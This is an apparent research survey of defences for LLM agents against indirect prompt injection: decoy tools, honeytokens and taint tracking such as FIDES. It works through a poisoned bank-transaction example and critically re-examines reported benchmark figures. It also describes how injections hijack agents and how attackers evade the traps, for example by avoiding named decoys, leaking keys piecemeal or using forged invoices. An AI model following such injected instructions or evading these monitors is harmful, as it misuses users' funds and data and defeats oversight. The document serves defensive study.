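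Step 3 involves no language model that an injection could manipulate. It is also fast. Rassul and Rashid report that this check and two others together add less than 50 milliseconds to each tool call. However, the monitor must recognise every format a call might use. Munirathinam found four formats in real agent software, some of which nest the tool's name inside another field.

Designs differ in what the decoy returns. AgentShield's decoys return an error, Beelzebub's report success, and HoneyMCP's can return invented cloud credentials. A convincing result keeps an intruder busy if the intruder is interacting with the tool directly. In an indirect injection, the attacker may never see the result, and the agent may pass the invented data to the user. An error seems safer in that case, although the agent may respond by trying a real tool.

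After the alarm, the operator can halt the run, alert a person and quarantine the source. HoneyMCP halts by default, returning an error for every later tool call in the session. In another mode, the session continues and the real tools also return fake data. That might suit a session with an outside attacker, but a bank's agent could tell a customer that an invoice had been paid when no money had moved.

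The alert should include the call's arguments, since they often show what the attacker wanted. They may also contain text the attacker wrote, so Zeltser advises cleaning them before forwarding them to a chat channel or another security system.

Quarantining the source is harder, because a decoy call doesn't identify the text that caused it. HoneyMCP logs the tools the agent called before the decoy but cannot guarantee a record of the conversation. In the banking example, the operator would know that the agent had read thirty transactions but would still have to find the poisoned one.

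An alarm also can't undo earlier steps. If the agent sends the €900 first and calls a decoy afterwards, the money has already gone.

### Prompt-shield's two alarms

Munirathinam's prompt-shield library has a decoy detector with five default names: `admin_shell`, `internal_debug_console`, `system_key_dump`, `sudo_execute_raw` and `priv_esc_helper`. Operators can register these as tools that do nothing, or use their own names instead. The detector gives a score of 0.95 when incoming text mentions one of the names as a separate word, and 1.0 when the agent calls the tool.

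The mention alarm is text matching, in effect a regular expression for five unusual names. It catches an attacker who copied one of the names from the public source code, but misses one who asks for administrator access without using any of them. It would also flag a security bulletin or prompt-shield's own documentation for containing one of the names.

Operators should count the two alarms separately, because only the call alarm depends on what the agent did. Munirathinam set both scores by hand, so a score of 0.95 does not mean that 95% of such alarms were real attacks.

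### Why a call is not a confirmed injection

Munirathinam argues that any call to a decoy confirms an indirect injection, with "one hundred percent precision", because no harmless query leads to those tools. His argument assumes that no legitimate task requires a decoy, which an operator can largely ensure by choosing decoys well. It also assumes that an agent calls only the tools its task requires unless someone has hijacked it. This second assumption is about how language models behave, so it needs to be tested by measurement.

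His evidence is twenty unit tests, which check that both alarms fire and that the detector recognises the different call formats. The tests do not measure how often an agent calls a decoy during ordinary work. He left the detector out of his benchmark comparison because testing it requires tool calls as well as text.

A call to a decoy tool shows that the agent did something its task should not have required, but not why. The agent may simply have made a mistake. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats calls to irrelevant tools as a known type of hallucination.

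In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a request that needed one tool but supplied only a different one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The models tried to use the irrelevant tool or made up a better one in 36% to 100% of cases. Versions with stronger reasoning did worse than their counterparts in every comparison.

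These percentages suggest that an innocent call to a decoy is most likely when the right tool is missing or has just failed. For example, an over-eager agent that cannot open a file might well try an administrator console. But the percentages are not decoy-call rates, because the models had no suitable tool, while a working bank agent usually does, and because the count includes calls to tools that didn't exist.

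Users can also trigger decoy calls directly. In HoneyMCP's attack demonstration, a user asks Claude to run `list_cloud_secrets` and show the credentials. Claude calls the decoy and the dashboard records an attack, although nobody has injected anything. The user might be a thief, a tester or someone curious about an odd name in the tool list. HoneyMCP demonstrates "zero false positives" with the question "What's 5 + 3?", which gives Claude no reason to call a decoy.

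Administrative work is another likely cause of decoy calls, especially when a decoy resembles a real tool. Beelzebub's article gives `search_audit_logs` as an example of a legitimate tool, and its sample decoys include `tool:system-log`, described as querying system logs. If an administrator asked an agent with both tools to check the logs for failed logins, an uncompromised agent could pick the decoy. HoneyMCP's catalogue includes `execute_shell_command`, and a coding agent may need to run shell commands every few minutes.

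To help distinguish these causes, an operator who suspects one transaction description can repeat the task in a sandbox several times with and without it. If the decoy calls occur only when the description is present, the description is probably the cause. A defence called MELON makes a similar comparison for every run, and Rassul and Rashid note that this doubles the computation. Making the comparison only after a decoy call would require far less computation.

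### How rare false calls must be

The base-rate problem from the first section applies to decoys too. Suppose a service handles a million runs, attackers hijack 100 of them, and the agent touches a decoy in 10 of those. Precision is then 10 / (10 + F), where F is the number of false calls. For 90% precision, F must be about 1.1, or roughly one false call per million runs.

| False decoy calls per million runs | Precision |
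|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 90.9% |
| 10 | 50.0% |
| 100 | 9.1% |
| 7,900 | 0.13% |

The last row comes from Rassul and Rashid's test of harmless runs. They ran all 97 of AgentDojo's user tasks five times with no attack present, 485 runs in total, and saw no alarms from the decoys or their other two checks. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate still extends up to 0.79%, which would mean about 7,900 false calls in a million runs.

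Even that limit is optimistic, because repeating one task five times is less informative than running five different tasks. If each task counts once, the upper limit rises to 3.8%. All the runs also used one model, GPT-4o-mini. By the same calculation, an operator would need about 3.5 million independent harmless runs without an alarm to be confident of 90% precision in the illustrative service.

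The true rate of false calls is probably far below these limits for a well-chosen decoy. A bank agent paying an invoice, for example, has no apparent reason to call `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`, one of AgentShield's decoys. But even a few false calls per million runs would matter, and a test of 485 runs would almost certainly miss them. A busy service could estimate the rate better by registering decoys, logging calls to them without acting on those calls, and investigating each one.

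Low precision also matters less for a honeypot tool than for a text filter. At 100 false calls per million runs, more than nine alarms in ten would be false, but the service would interrupt only 0.01% of its runs by mistake. PIGuard, by contrast, blocked more than half of AgentDojo tasks. Halting the run is therefore reasonable even when the alarm is probably false, but blocking a supplier or accusing a customer requires better evidence.

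### Obvious names and plausible names

Rassul and Rashid argue that a decoy's name must be obviously malicious, so that a normal agent never uses it by accident. Beelzebub's developers advise making decoys look legitimate and attractive. Zeltser prefers names that sound like internal services, such as `secrets_vault_read`, because a generic name feels like bait.

The disagreement is partly about who has to be fooled. Zeltser's decoy must convince an intruder who is choosing where to look next. In an indirect injection, the attacker may never see the tool list. The user's own model matches the attacker's instruction to a tool, so the decoy has to be a better match than any real tool.

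A hijacked model may not call a honeypot tool with an obviously malicious name. It might send a contact list to a supposed auditor but not call a tool with "attacker" in its name, especially if it could use `send_email` instead. It is more likely to choose a honeypot over the real tools if the name is plausible, but a plausible name is also more likely to attract innocent calls, as `tool:system-log` might.

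HoneyMCP's default mode seems like a reasonable compromise. A language model examines the server and generates decoys to suit it, such as `bypass_file_permissions` for a file server. That name fits the setting, but few honest tasks require bypassing file permissions. Operators could still test such names on ordinary traffic and remove any that agents call during harmless runs.

Attackers who learn the decoys' names are also a problem, because an injection can tell the agent to avoid those tools. Prompt-shield's default names are public. In another of HoneyMCP's demonstrations, a user asks Claude which tools it has, and the expected answer lists the decoys alongside the real ones. An attacker who is also a customer could ask the same question. The answer wouldn't label the decoys, but the attacker could easily recognize one from a name like `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`.

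Attacking agents can also recognize traps set for them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that one such agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt included specific clues, compared with 19% without them.

### Honeytokens

A honeytoken is a fake credential or record whose appearance in an outgoing call signals a compromise. AgentShield plants five: an API key, an administrator's password, a database connection string, an internal web address and the path to an SSH key. A monitor searches the arguments of every tool call for these values. Honeytokens can therefore catch an attack that uses only real tools, such as an injection that makes the agent e-mail a password to a stranger, but not the fraudulent €900 payment, which contains no stolen secret.

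Honeytokens are difficult to place. Rassul and Rashid consider them safe from false alarms when they sit where a legitimate agent has no reason to read, but an attack can reach them only if the agent can. In AgentShield's standard benchmark runs, the agents never opened the files that held the fake credentials. If the operator puts a honeytoken in a more ordinary place, such as a settings file, a user who asks the agent to e-mail a backup of that file will set off the alarm.

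A honeytoken also has to resemble a real credential, or an attacker can filter it out. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) count how often each character follows another in a collection of real credentials, add random noise to the counts, and use the noisy counts to generate honeytokens.

In the abstract on ICML's website, *Caught in the Act(ivation)* claims a "formal ε-indistinguishability bound" for these honeytokens. The noise provides differential privacy, which protects the real credentials in the collection by limiting how much any one of them can influence the published counts. Chauhan and Revankar acknowledge in the paper itself that this does not prove an attacker can't tell a honeytoken from a real key.

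Privacy and realism can conflict. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger privacy, but with enough noise the honeytokens become random strings that look nothing like real keys. The evidence for realism comes from statistical tests, including a neural network trained to spot the fakes, but an attacker might find a difference that those tests missed.

Chauhan and Revankar also give a simple formula for the chance of catching a theft. If the model can see m real credentials and k honeytokens, and the attacker takes one at random, the chance of detection is

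k / (m + k) × (1 − β),

where β is the chance that the detector misses a honeytoken that has leaked. With one real key, four honeytokens and a β of 1%, roughly what they measured in a small test, the chance is 79%. An attacker who copies all five keys takes the honeytokens too. But if the context shows which key opens the database, the attacker can take that one and avoid the rest, and the chance falls towards zero.

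On a mixture of single-turn attack benchmarks, a honeytoken detector used alone caught 30% of attacks and raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. On 50 synthetic conversations that each leaked a secret over 20 turns, a honeytoken baseline caught 6%. A monitor that looks for a complete fake key will miss a key that the agent leaks one character at a time. It will also miss an encoded key unless it decodes the text first.

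The detector reads only the text that the model writes. Chauhan and Revankar call tool-call arguments a severe blind spot, since many agents use credentials mainly in tool calls. AgentShield's monitor checks those arguments, so a deployment should check both the text and the arguments. It is even better if the software that runs the tools inserts the real credentials itself, so that the model never sees them. Then m is zero, and any key an injection can extract from the model's context is a fake.

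## What honeypot tools catch and miss in tests

Most of the measured evidence on honeypot tools as a defence against indirect injection comes from Rassul and Rashid's study of AgentShield. In that study, AgentShield caught more than 90% of successful attacks on two commercial models. But AgentShield combines decoys with a list of approved values, and that list raised most of the alarms.

### AgentShield's main test

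AgentShield checks every tool call in three ways before the tool runs. It looks for calls to three decoy tools: `export_all_user_data`, `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server` and `system_admin_console`. It searches the call's arguments for five fake credentials. It also compares the arguments with an allowlist of approved values, and flags a transfer to an unknown account or an e-mail to an unapproved domain. The allowlist involves no deception, and the operator must write one for each environment.

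Rassul and Rashid wrote 128 attack prompts in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mix of English and Kurdish. Typical prompts tell the agent to transfer $500 to a given account or to forward any passwords it finds. They ran each prompt in all four AgentDojo applications, which gave 512 attacked runs per model.

| Model | Attempts that raised an alarm | Decoy alarms | Allowlist alarms | Successful attacks caught |
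|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 15 | 120 | 117 of 129 (90.7%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 59 | 127 | 125 of 125 (100%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 0 | 105 | No rate given |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 8 | 106 | No rate given |

The share of attempts that raised an alarm looks low because the models ignored many of the injections, which left AgentShield nothing to detect. The conditional detection rate in the last column is a fairer measure. AgentShield raised no false alarms on harmless runs, but those runs used only GPT-4o-mini, so its false alarm rate with the other three models is unknown.

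### How much of the detection comes from decoys

Across the four models, the decoy tools fired 82 times and the allowlist fired 458 times. The percentages in the table imply that about 633 attacked runs raised an alarm, so decoys were involved in at most 13% of those runs.

Rassul and Rashid don't report which check caught each successful attack, but their counts set an upper limit on the share caught by decoys. Even if all 15 decoy alarms on GPT-4o-mini came from successful attacks, decoys caught only 15 of 129, or 12%. On GPT-5-mini the limit is 59 of 125, or 47%. An operator who installs decoy tools without an allowlist should therefore expect to catch far fewer than 90% of successful attacks.

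Rassul and Rashid report that the fake credentials were never triggered in these runs. They say the credentials did catch attacks designed to steal them, but don't give a number.

### Figures that conflict

Rassul and Rashid state that the fake credentials never fired, but the decoys and the allowlist account for at most 135 of about 182 alarms on GPT-4o-mini, and for 105 of 132 on Llama. They also write that only the fake credentials fired on Llama, which contradicts both that statement and the 105 allowlist alarms. They report decoy calls in 19.4% of GPT-5-mini runs, but 59 of 512 runs is 11.5%.

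The most serious conflict is in the number of successful attacks. The 125 successes on GPT-5-mini would be 24.4% of its 512 runs, yet when Rassul and Rashid ran the model without AgentShield, 0.0% of attacks succeeded. For GPT-4o-mini, the success rate is 25.2% by the first count and 10.0% without AgentShield. They may have used two definitions of success. AgentShield caught 117 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and 125 on GPT-5-mini, very close to the 120 and 127 alarms from the allowlist. If an attack counted as successful whenever the agent passed on a value the attacker had chosen, the allowlist would catch nearly every success by definition. This is only a guess, but until someone explains the 125 successes, the 100% detection rate on GPT-5-mini is weak evidence of how well AgentShield detects attacks.

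The number of allowlist alarms also varies little, from 105 to 127, even though success rates without a defence range from 0.0% to 10.0%. On Llama, about 9 attacks (1.8%) succeeded, but there were 105 allowlist alarms. Some of those alarms could come from attacks that the agent began but did not finish. But the detection rate on Llama and DeepSeek-V3 is close to one in four in every language, which would also happen if the allowlist raised an alarm on every run in one of the four applications, regardless of the attack. The harmless runs on GPT-4o-mini count against that explanation because they raised no alarms. Harmless runs on Llama would test it directly.

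Rassul and Rashid claim that detection holds across languages, with a gap of at most 6.4 percentage points between English and Kurdish. But their detection rates for GPT-4o-mini are 45.3% in English and 34.4% in Kurdish, a gap of 10.9 points. The model may obey fewer Kurdish instructions, so this gap doesn't show that the traps work less well in Kurdish.

All of these could be reporting errors. The code and prompts are public, so another team could rerun the experiment and find out.

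### Attackers who know about the traps

For their adaptive test, Rassul and Rashid wrote 48 more attacks based on three levels of attacker knowledge. Some require knowing only that a defence exists, others include the decoys' names, and the rest require full knowledge of all three checks. One attack in the last group tells the agent to use the memo field because the software checks account numbers. They ran each attack in three languages with three repeats.

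| Model | Runs | Successful attacks | Evaded detection | Decoy calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 429 | 43 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 429 | 0 | No successes to detect | 52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 432 | 17 | 5 (29.4%) | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 432 | 24 | 2 (8.3%) | 16 |

The claim of zero evasions on commercial models is based entirely on GPT-4o-mini, because no attack succeeded on GPT-5-mini. Catching 43 out of 43 is a good result, but the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 8%, and the repeats make the uncertainty larger.

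Rassul and Rashid trace all seven evasions to two faults in the allowlist. DeepSeek-V3 put stolen credentials into a password field that the allowlist didn't cover, and Llama sometimes added spaces to account numbers, which broke the exact match. The second explanation is puzzling because an allowlist flags anything that isn't on it, so a number with extra spaces should have caused a false alarm, not a miss. Perhaps the code first identifies account numbers by their format and skips text that doesn't fit. It would be much worse if the code looked for the particular accounts used in the test attacks, since a real operator wouldn't know an attacker's accounts in advance.

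The adaptive test doesn't show how well warnings keep agents from calling decoys. Rassul and Rashid conclude that warnings don't reliably work because agents called decoys 87 times despite being warned that the tool was a trap. But that figure counts every decoy call in the test (15 + 52 + 4 + 16), and one of the attacks tells the agent to run `export_all_user_data`. An agent that calls a decoy because the injection named it hasn't ignored a warning. Measuring the effect of warnings would require running the same attack with and without one.

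GPT-5-mini made 52 of those calls, although Rassul and Rashid say that it refused every attack before it could do anything. A model that calls `export_all_user_data` on an attacker's instructions hasn't refused. Presumably the calls didn't count as successful attacks because a decoy has no effect. This lets decoys expose an agent that obeys injections before it does any damage, but it also means that some attacks in the test had no target except the decoy. Such attacks are easy to detect, and few real attackers would ask for a tool the defender invented.

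### A classifier trained on the alarms

Rassul and Rashid also used decoy calls as training labels. They described each run with 30 features, such as how many tools the agent called and whether it gathered data before changing anything. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to separate runs with a decoy call from harmless ones. On new data, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.996 out of a possible 1. The classifier raised no false alarms on 525 harmless runs. A version trained only on OpenAI's models scored 0.990 on Llama and DeepSeek-V3, and one trained only on English attacks scored 0.997 on the other languages.

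These scores show that runs which set off a trap resemble one another. They don't measure how well the classifier detects attacks that touch no trap, because those attacks were never labeled as attacks in the test. The classifier might not distinguish an inconspicuous theft through `send_email` from a harmless run. If the features include the decoy call itself, the task is even easier, because the extra call changes the counts. Rassul and Rashid acknowledge that the classifier does not cover compromises that evade all three checks.

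The transfer score of 0.990 also needs more explanation. Llama and DeepSeek-V3 made only 28 decoy calls in the two main tests, so the score either is based on very few attacked runs or includes data from other runs or alarms.

### An independent test on two benchmarks

Rassul and Rashid used only AgentDojo. They tried to repeat the study on InjecAgent, but fewer than 1% of its attacks succeeded on current models, which left almost nothing to detect.

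*APEX* (2026) provides an outside test of AgentShield, one of 13 existing defences it compares with the new one it proposes, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent. On AgentDojo, AgentShield cut the attack success rate from 17.0% to 0.48%, which corresponds to a drop from 107 to 3 of the benchmark's 629 cases. On the part of Agent Security Bench that plants injections in tool results, it cut the rate only from 59.8% to 42.5%.

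The difference probably arises because Agent Security Bench gives the agent extra tools built for the attacker's goals, so a hijacked agent can carry out the instruction directly without using a decoy. Part of the gap could also come from the set-up, since the developers of a competing system ran the test and AgentShield needs a new allowlist for each environment. The results aren't broken down by check, so it's unclear how much the decoys contributed on either benchmark.

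With AgentShield on and no attack present, the agent completed 83.5% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, down from 88.7%, a difference of five tasks. False alarms, confusion from the extra tools or ordinary variation between runs could explain the drop, but it is a reason not to treat the result of zero false alarms on GPT-4o-mini as settled.

### Attacks that need only the real tools

The €900 transfer in the banking example doesn't trigger a decoy or a fake credential, because the agent only needs `send_money`. Better names or more decoys wouldn't help, since a real tool already does exactly what the attacker asks.

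AgentShield's allowlist would flag the €900 payment if the stranger's account weren't on the list, but it would also flag the first payment to any new supplier. The allowlist can be complete in a test bank because the set of accounts is fixed, but real customers often pay new people.

Poisoned text could also come from an approved supplier, who might write in an invoice that the agent should pay €900 when the customer owes €90. The tool, recipient and format are all normal, so the payment passes every check. Rassul and Rashid give a similar example, in which an attack e-mails an already approved contact, and they accept missing such attacks as a trade-off of monitoring tool calls.

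### Traps beside the path and traps on it

*APEX* makes the general objection that a decoy is separate from the task, so an attacker has no need to touch it. *Optional Traps*, a November 2026 study, provides some direct evidence, but its agents are trying to break into a server themselves, unlike assistants that someone has hijacked.

In the first experiment, a local model with 9.7 billion parameters attacked a mock records service. The service had a debug page that leaked a working key, and decoys such as a backup file containing a fake key. In both versions of the decoy set-up, the model read the real key and exported the records in six requests, without requesting a decoy. Each version had only one session, so the results don't show how often this would happen.

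The next experiment put the trap where the agent was already going to look. It used a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, and 20 sessions per condition.

| Condition | Debug page | Records exported | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened with a trap | Offers a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

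Removing the leak prevented every theft, with or without the trap. The trap also detected any client that used the fake key and blocked it for 15 minutes. With 20 sessions, the attack's true success rate against either defence could still be as high as 16%. But the comparison is better designed than AgentShield's, because the hardened condition separates the effect of the trap from that of an ordinary fix. A similar test of AgentShield would run the allowlist alone, the decoys alone and the two together.

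A hijacked assistant tries to carry out an instruction with the tools it has, whereas these attackers explore a server in search of a key. Once the assistant finds a real tool that fits the instruction, it can ignore everything else, just as an attacker can after finding the leaked key. *Say Shibboleth* avoids this problem with intruders by making the trap a condition for getting what they want, but an operator can't easily do that to an assistant without getting in the user's way.

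*APEX* plants decoy values instead of decoy tools. In the banking example, the software could replace the stranger's account number with an invented one before the agent reads the transactions. If the invented number then appeared in a call to `send_money`, the agent would have used a value that the task never required, and the software would block the payment. This would catch the €900 transfer even though the agent used a legitimate tool. To leave the invoice's account number unchanged, the software must identify which values the task requires. *APEX* does this from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content.

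The full system also checks each action against what the user authorised. Without that check, the decoy values reduced attack success from 36.2% to 4.2% on MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, and from 28.9% to 2.2% on SkillInject, which hides instructions in files that teach an agent a new procedure. On Agent Security Bench, they reduced it only from 59.8% to 57.6%. The attacks there mostly called tools that the user hadn't authorised, and a simple rule can reject such calls without decoys. These figures come from the system's developers.

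### Harmless agents that take the bait

In one engagement in *Optional Traps*, a legitimate agent lost its access even though nobody had attacked it. It had the correct key in its prompt, but it fetched the debug page and used the key it found there instead. This happened once, with a small model, but harmless conventional software would not have tried a second key when it already had one that worked.

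Anand and Chattaraj (2026) measured this sort of mistake on a larger scale in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*. To study why agents choose the wrong tool, they ran eight models three times on each of 120 harmless tasks, adding decoys that resembled the tools the tasks needed. Claude Opus 4.8 called a decoy in 11 of 360 runs, GPT-5.2 in 110, GPT-4.1 in 155 and Llama 3.1 8B in 162.

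The decoys that models called most often appeared to offer more power than the task required. When asked to convert five miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units` instead of `convert_units`. Others were privileged versions of ordinary tools, such as `private_read_file`, which GPT-4.1 called when asked to read a local text file. The six commercial models called these privileged decoys in an average of 9.4% of the tasks that included one.

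These decoys were designed to be tempting, so the rates don't apply to a tool called `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`. They are relevant to decoys made to look plausible and useful, as honeypot developers commonly advise. On a busy service, even a rate far below 9.4% would produce many more false alarms than there are real attacks. We therefore can't assume that other decoys would match AgentShield's three, which raised no false alarms on harmless runs.

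Decoys can also reduce an agent's task success. Adding them lowered GPT-5.2's by 11 percentage points, while the two Anthropic models showed no significant change. Obvious security decoys would probably do less harm.

### Reports from real deployments

There is very little field data on how often decoys fire in ordinary use. *The State of Prompt Injection in 2026*, from Decoy, which sells honeypot tools, claims that most triggers come from injections in tool results and that the company's decoy `execute_command` accounts for 40% of them. It doesn't give the number of triggers, runs or customers, or explain how anyone confirmed that a trigger was an attack. A coding agent might call a tool with that name in ordinary work. Decoy argues, reasonably but without measurements, that such a call is unambiguous on a system that otherwise only edits documents.

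## Taint tracking: labels, rules and the check before a tool call

Taint tracking can stop the €900 transfer that text detectors and honeypot tools can miss, because it checks where the account number came from.

### Taint analysis in ordinary programs

Taint analysis dates back to compiler security research in the 1970s, according to Munirathinam. Untrusted data enters a program at a source, such as a web form. Propagation rules carry the mark from each value to anything the program computes from it. A sanitiser makes the data safe for a particular use and removes the mark. A sink is an action in which marked data could do harm, such as a database command. This login page has a source and a sink but no sanitiser:

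```
name  = read_form("name")                       # source: marked
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name='" + name + "'"   # marked, because name is
run_sql(query)                                  # sink: alarm
```

The alarm is correct, because this code is open to SQL injection. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) lists research on such flaws in C programs, operating-system kernels, web applications and firmware. The same method can protect secrets. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* (2026) describes how tools such as FlowDroid search an app's code for paths that carry private data, such as the phone's location, to network connections and logs.

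An agent also has sources and sinks, but a language model sits between them. When a program joins two strings, an analyst knows which inputs affected the result. A model may copy a sentence, paraphrase it or follow it as an instruction, and its output doesn't reliably show which of these it did. The simplest safe rule is to assume that everything the model has read affects everything it writes afterwards.

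### Labels and how they combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give this rule a mathematical form. Every value carries an integrity label, which marks whether an untrusted party may have influenced it. The simplest version has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with the order T ⊑ U. Trusted data may flow into an untrusted place, but untrusted data may not flow into a trusted one. When a step combines several inputs, its output takes their join, written ⊔, which is the least trusted label among them:

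T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

U ⊔ U = U

Labels ordered in this way form a lattice. The approach comes from Denning's 1976 model, in which data may flow only to places whose label is at least as restrictive as its own.

Confidentiality labels follow the same pattern, with public below secret, and a value can carry a label of each kind. In larger lattices, a label can list everyone who may have written a piece of data, and the join of two labels is the union of their lists. A label can also list permitted readers, in which case the join keeps only the people on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one file, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a document that combines them.

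Labelling data with lists of writers could help the bank, because a rule could then accept an account number that only the supplier could have influenced and reject one that the stranger could have influenced. With two labels, a rule can't make this distinction because the supplier's invoice and the stranger's description are both U.

The labels have an effect only at a sink. Suppose the agent wants to call a tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ. Costa and colleagues' basic rule permits a consequential call only if

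ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T,

where ℓ_f is the label of the decision to call the tool and the others are the labels of its arguments. A single U is enough to block the call. Narisetty and colleagues relate this to Biba's integrity model, which lowers a subject's integrity level when it reads less trusted data and forbids it from writing to anything above its new level.

### The rules applied to the poisoned transaction

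For an ordinary agent that adds every tool result to its conversation, the whole procedure fits in a few lines. This is a simplified version of Costa and colleagues' algorithm:

```
context = T                      # system prompt and user's request

repeat:
    call = model(conversation)
    label the tool choice and each argument with context

    if the tool is consequential and join(labels in call) = U:
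        block the call
    else:
        result = run(call)
        label(result) = join(labels in call, labels of data the tool read)
        add result to conversation
        context = join(context, label(result))
```

Tool results can carry a separate label for each field, as the transaction rows do here:

| Value | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | T | The customer wrote it |
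| Call to `get_transactions` | T | The model has read only trusted text |
| Dates and amounts in the thirty rows | T | The bank's system generated them |
| Descriptions in the thirty rows | U | Strangers can write in this field |
| Context after the model reads the rows | U | T ⊔ U = U |
| Decision to call `send_money` | U | The model made it in a U context |
| Stranger's account number and €900 | U | The model wrote them in a U context |

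The call to `send_money` is consequential and its labels join to U, so the software blocks it. It doesn't need to recognise the description as an attack.

But the agent can't pay the real invoice either. Its context became U when it read the transactions and stays U for the rest of the run. Even if the customer had typed the supplier's account number into the request, the payment would fail, because the model would copy the number in a U context. This is over-tainting, which means marking so much data as untrusted that legitimate actions fail or need approval. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) similarly concludes that an ordinary tool-calling agent has no real use for an e-mail function that checks labels, because the check would always fail.

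Labels also have to stay attached when data is stored. If the agent copies a stranger's description into a file and opens the file an hour later, the text still comes from the stranger. Costa and colleagues therefore label stored data. Anything a tool may write gets the join of the labels in the call and the labels of everything the tool may have read.

### How FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the context

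Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which reduces over-tainting by hiding untrusted text from the main model. Its central component, the planner, is ordinary software that decides when to query the model, run a tool or answer the user.

When a tool returns a result, the planner compares each field's label with the context's label. If the field is less trusted, the planner stores it as a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name as an argument in a later call, and the planner replaces it with the real value just before the tool runs. The context keeps its label because the untrusted text never enters it.

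The idea extends Willison's Dual LLM pattern of 2023, in which a privileged model makes decisions while a second model without tools reads untrusted text. FIDES hides only data that would change the context's label, so the model can still read the dates and amounts. In the banking example, the run would go like this:

1. The agent calls `get_transactions`. The model receives thirty dates and amounts, plus thirty variable names in place of the descriptions.
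2. It calls `read_file`. The invoice is untrusted, so the model receives another variable name.
3. It asks a separate, isolated model for the account number in the invoice. The answer goes into a new variable labelled U. A second query does the same for the amount due.
4. It calls `send_money` with those two variables as arguments.

The model never reads the stranger's message, so the message can't directly prompt it to send €900. The decision to pay is labelled T because the model made it after reading only the customer's request and trusted fields. The account number and amount are still labelled U.

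The isolated model has no tools, but it can still fall for an injection and could return a wrong account number if the invoice contains a hidden instruction. If the planner passed it the invoice and the transaction descriptions in one query, the stranger could also influence the account number. With only two labels, the answer would be labelled U whether or not the query included the descriptions, so the label wouldn't show whether the stranger could have influenced it.

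### Tasks that depend on what the text contains

Hiding data works best when the agent can plan without reading it. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain. One example is sending a colleague a summary of three e-mails. A data-dependent task requires different calls for different data, such as reading three e-mails and creating a calendar event if one proposes a meeting. They classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as data dependent, compared with about 44% of its banking tasks.

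For such tasks, the FIDES planner has a tool that reveals a variable to the main model. Revealing the e-mails would make the context U. A safer method is a constrained query, which forces the isolated model's answer into a fixed format:

1. The planner asks the isolated model whether any e-mail requests a meeting and accepts only true or false.
2. It reveals that one-word answer to the main model.
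3. If the answer is true, it asks the isolated model to extract the date, time and participants into a hidden variable.
4. It creates the event from that variable.

Costa and colleagues add the answer's format to its label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit of information and a choice among three actions at most about 1.6 bits, while free text has no fixed limit. A policy can then allow a consequential tool call after the model reads an untrusted yes-or-no answer, but block it after the model reads untrusted free text.

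This is a form of endorsement, a deliberate, rule-bound step that raises untrusted data to trusted. It prevents text in an e-mail from introducing a new plan, but an attacker may need to control only one bit. If the planner pays an invoice whenever a check for a manager's approval returns true, a forged approval is enough to trigger the payment.

Under the join rule, a context containing ten untrusted yes-or-no answers has the same label as a context containing one, even though ten answers can distinguish 1,024 cases rather than two. A policy meant to limit an attacker's total influence would have to count the answers as well as check their format.

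Costa and colleagues left constrained queries out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them. They therefore support endorsing short answers with an argument based on the design, not with a measured result.

### Which calls a policy allows

The strict sink rule would still block the invoice payment because its account number is untrusted. In their tests, Costa and colleagues assigned a more permissive policy to each sensitive tool.

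| Policy | When the call may run | Examples of tools |
|---|---|---|
| P1* | The model chose the call in a trusted context; argument labels don't matter | `send_money`, `update_password`, `delete_email` |
| P* | The recipients may read the data and the message has no untrusted link, or the model chose the call in a trusted context | `send_email`, `send_channel_message` |
| P** | The recipients may read the data, the message has no untrusted link, and the model chose the call in a trusted context | `add_calendar_event_participants` |

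The rule about links stops a message from leaking data by including the data in a web address. Under P*, an injection could still make an agent send a colleague an unwanted message, as long as the message contains only data the colleague is allowed to read.

P1* lets the agent pay the invoice, but it also lets the agent pay a forged one. If an attacker replaced the file with one containing a different account number, the decision to pay would still be labeled T, so P1* would allow the payment even though the account number is labeled U. Costa and colleagues report that their policies stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated them, but this payment would not violate P1*.

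A bank could check the account number separately. It could accept an untrusted number only if it matched a payee the customer had already saved, or it could show the customer the name and amount and ask for approval. Both checks are endorsements. The saved list limits a forger to existing payees, though the amount still needs its own check. Approval also allows payments to new suppliers, but Costa and colleagues warn that people who receive many such requests stop reading them carefully.

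Operators must decide which tools are consequential when they choose policies. Microsoft suggests assuming that an attacker who injects instructions can make an agent do anything it could do for a user. Even a search may be consequential, because the query can reveal private data to whoever runs the website.

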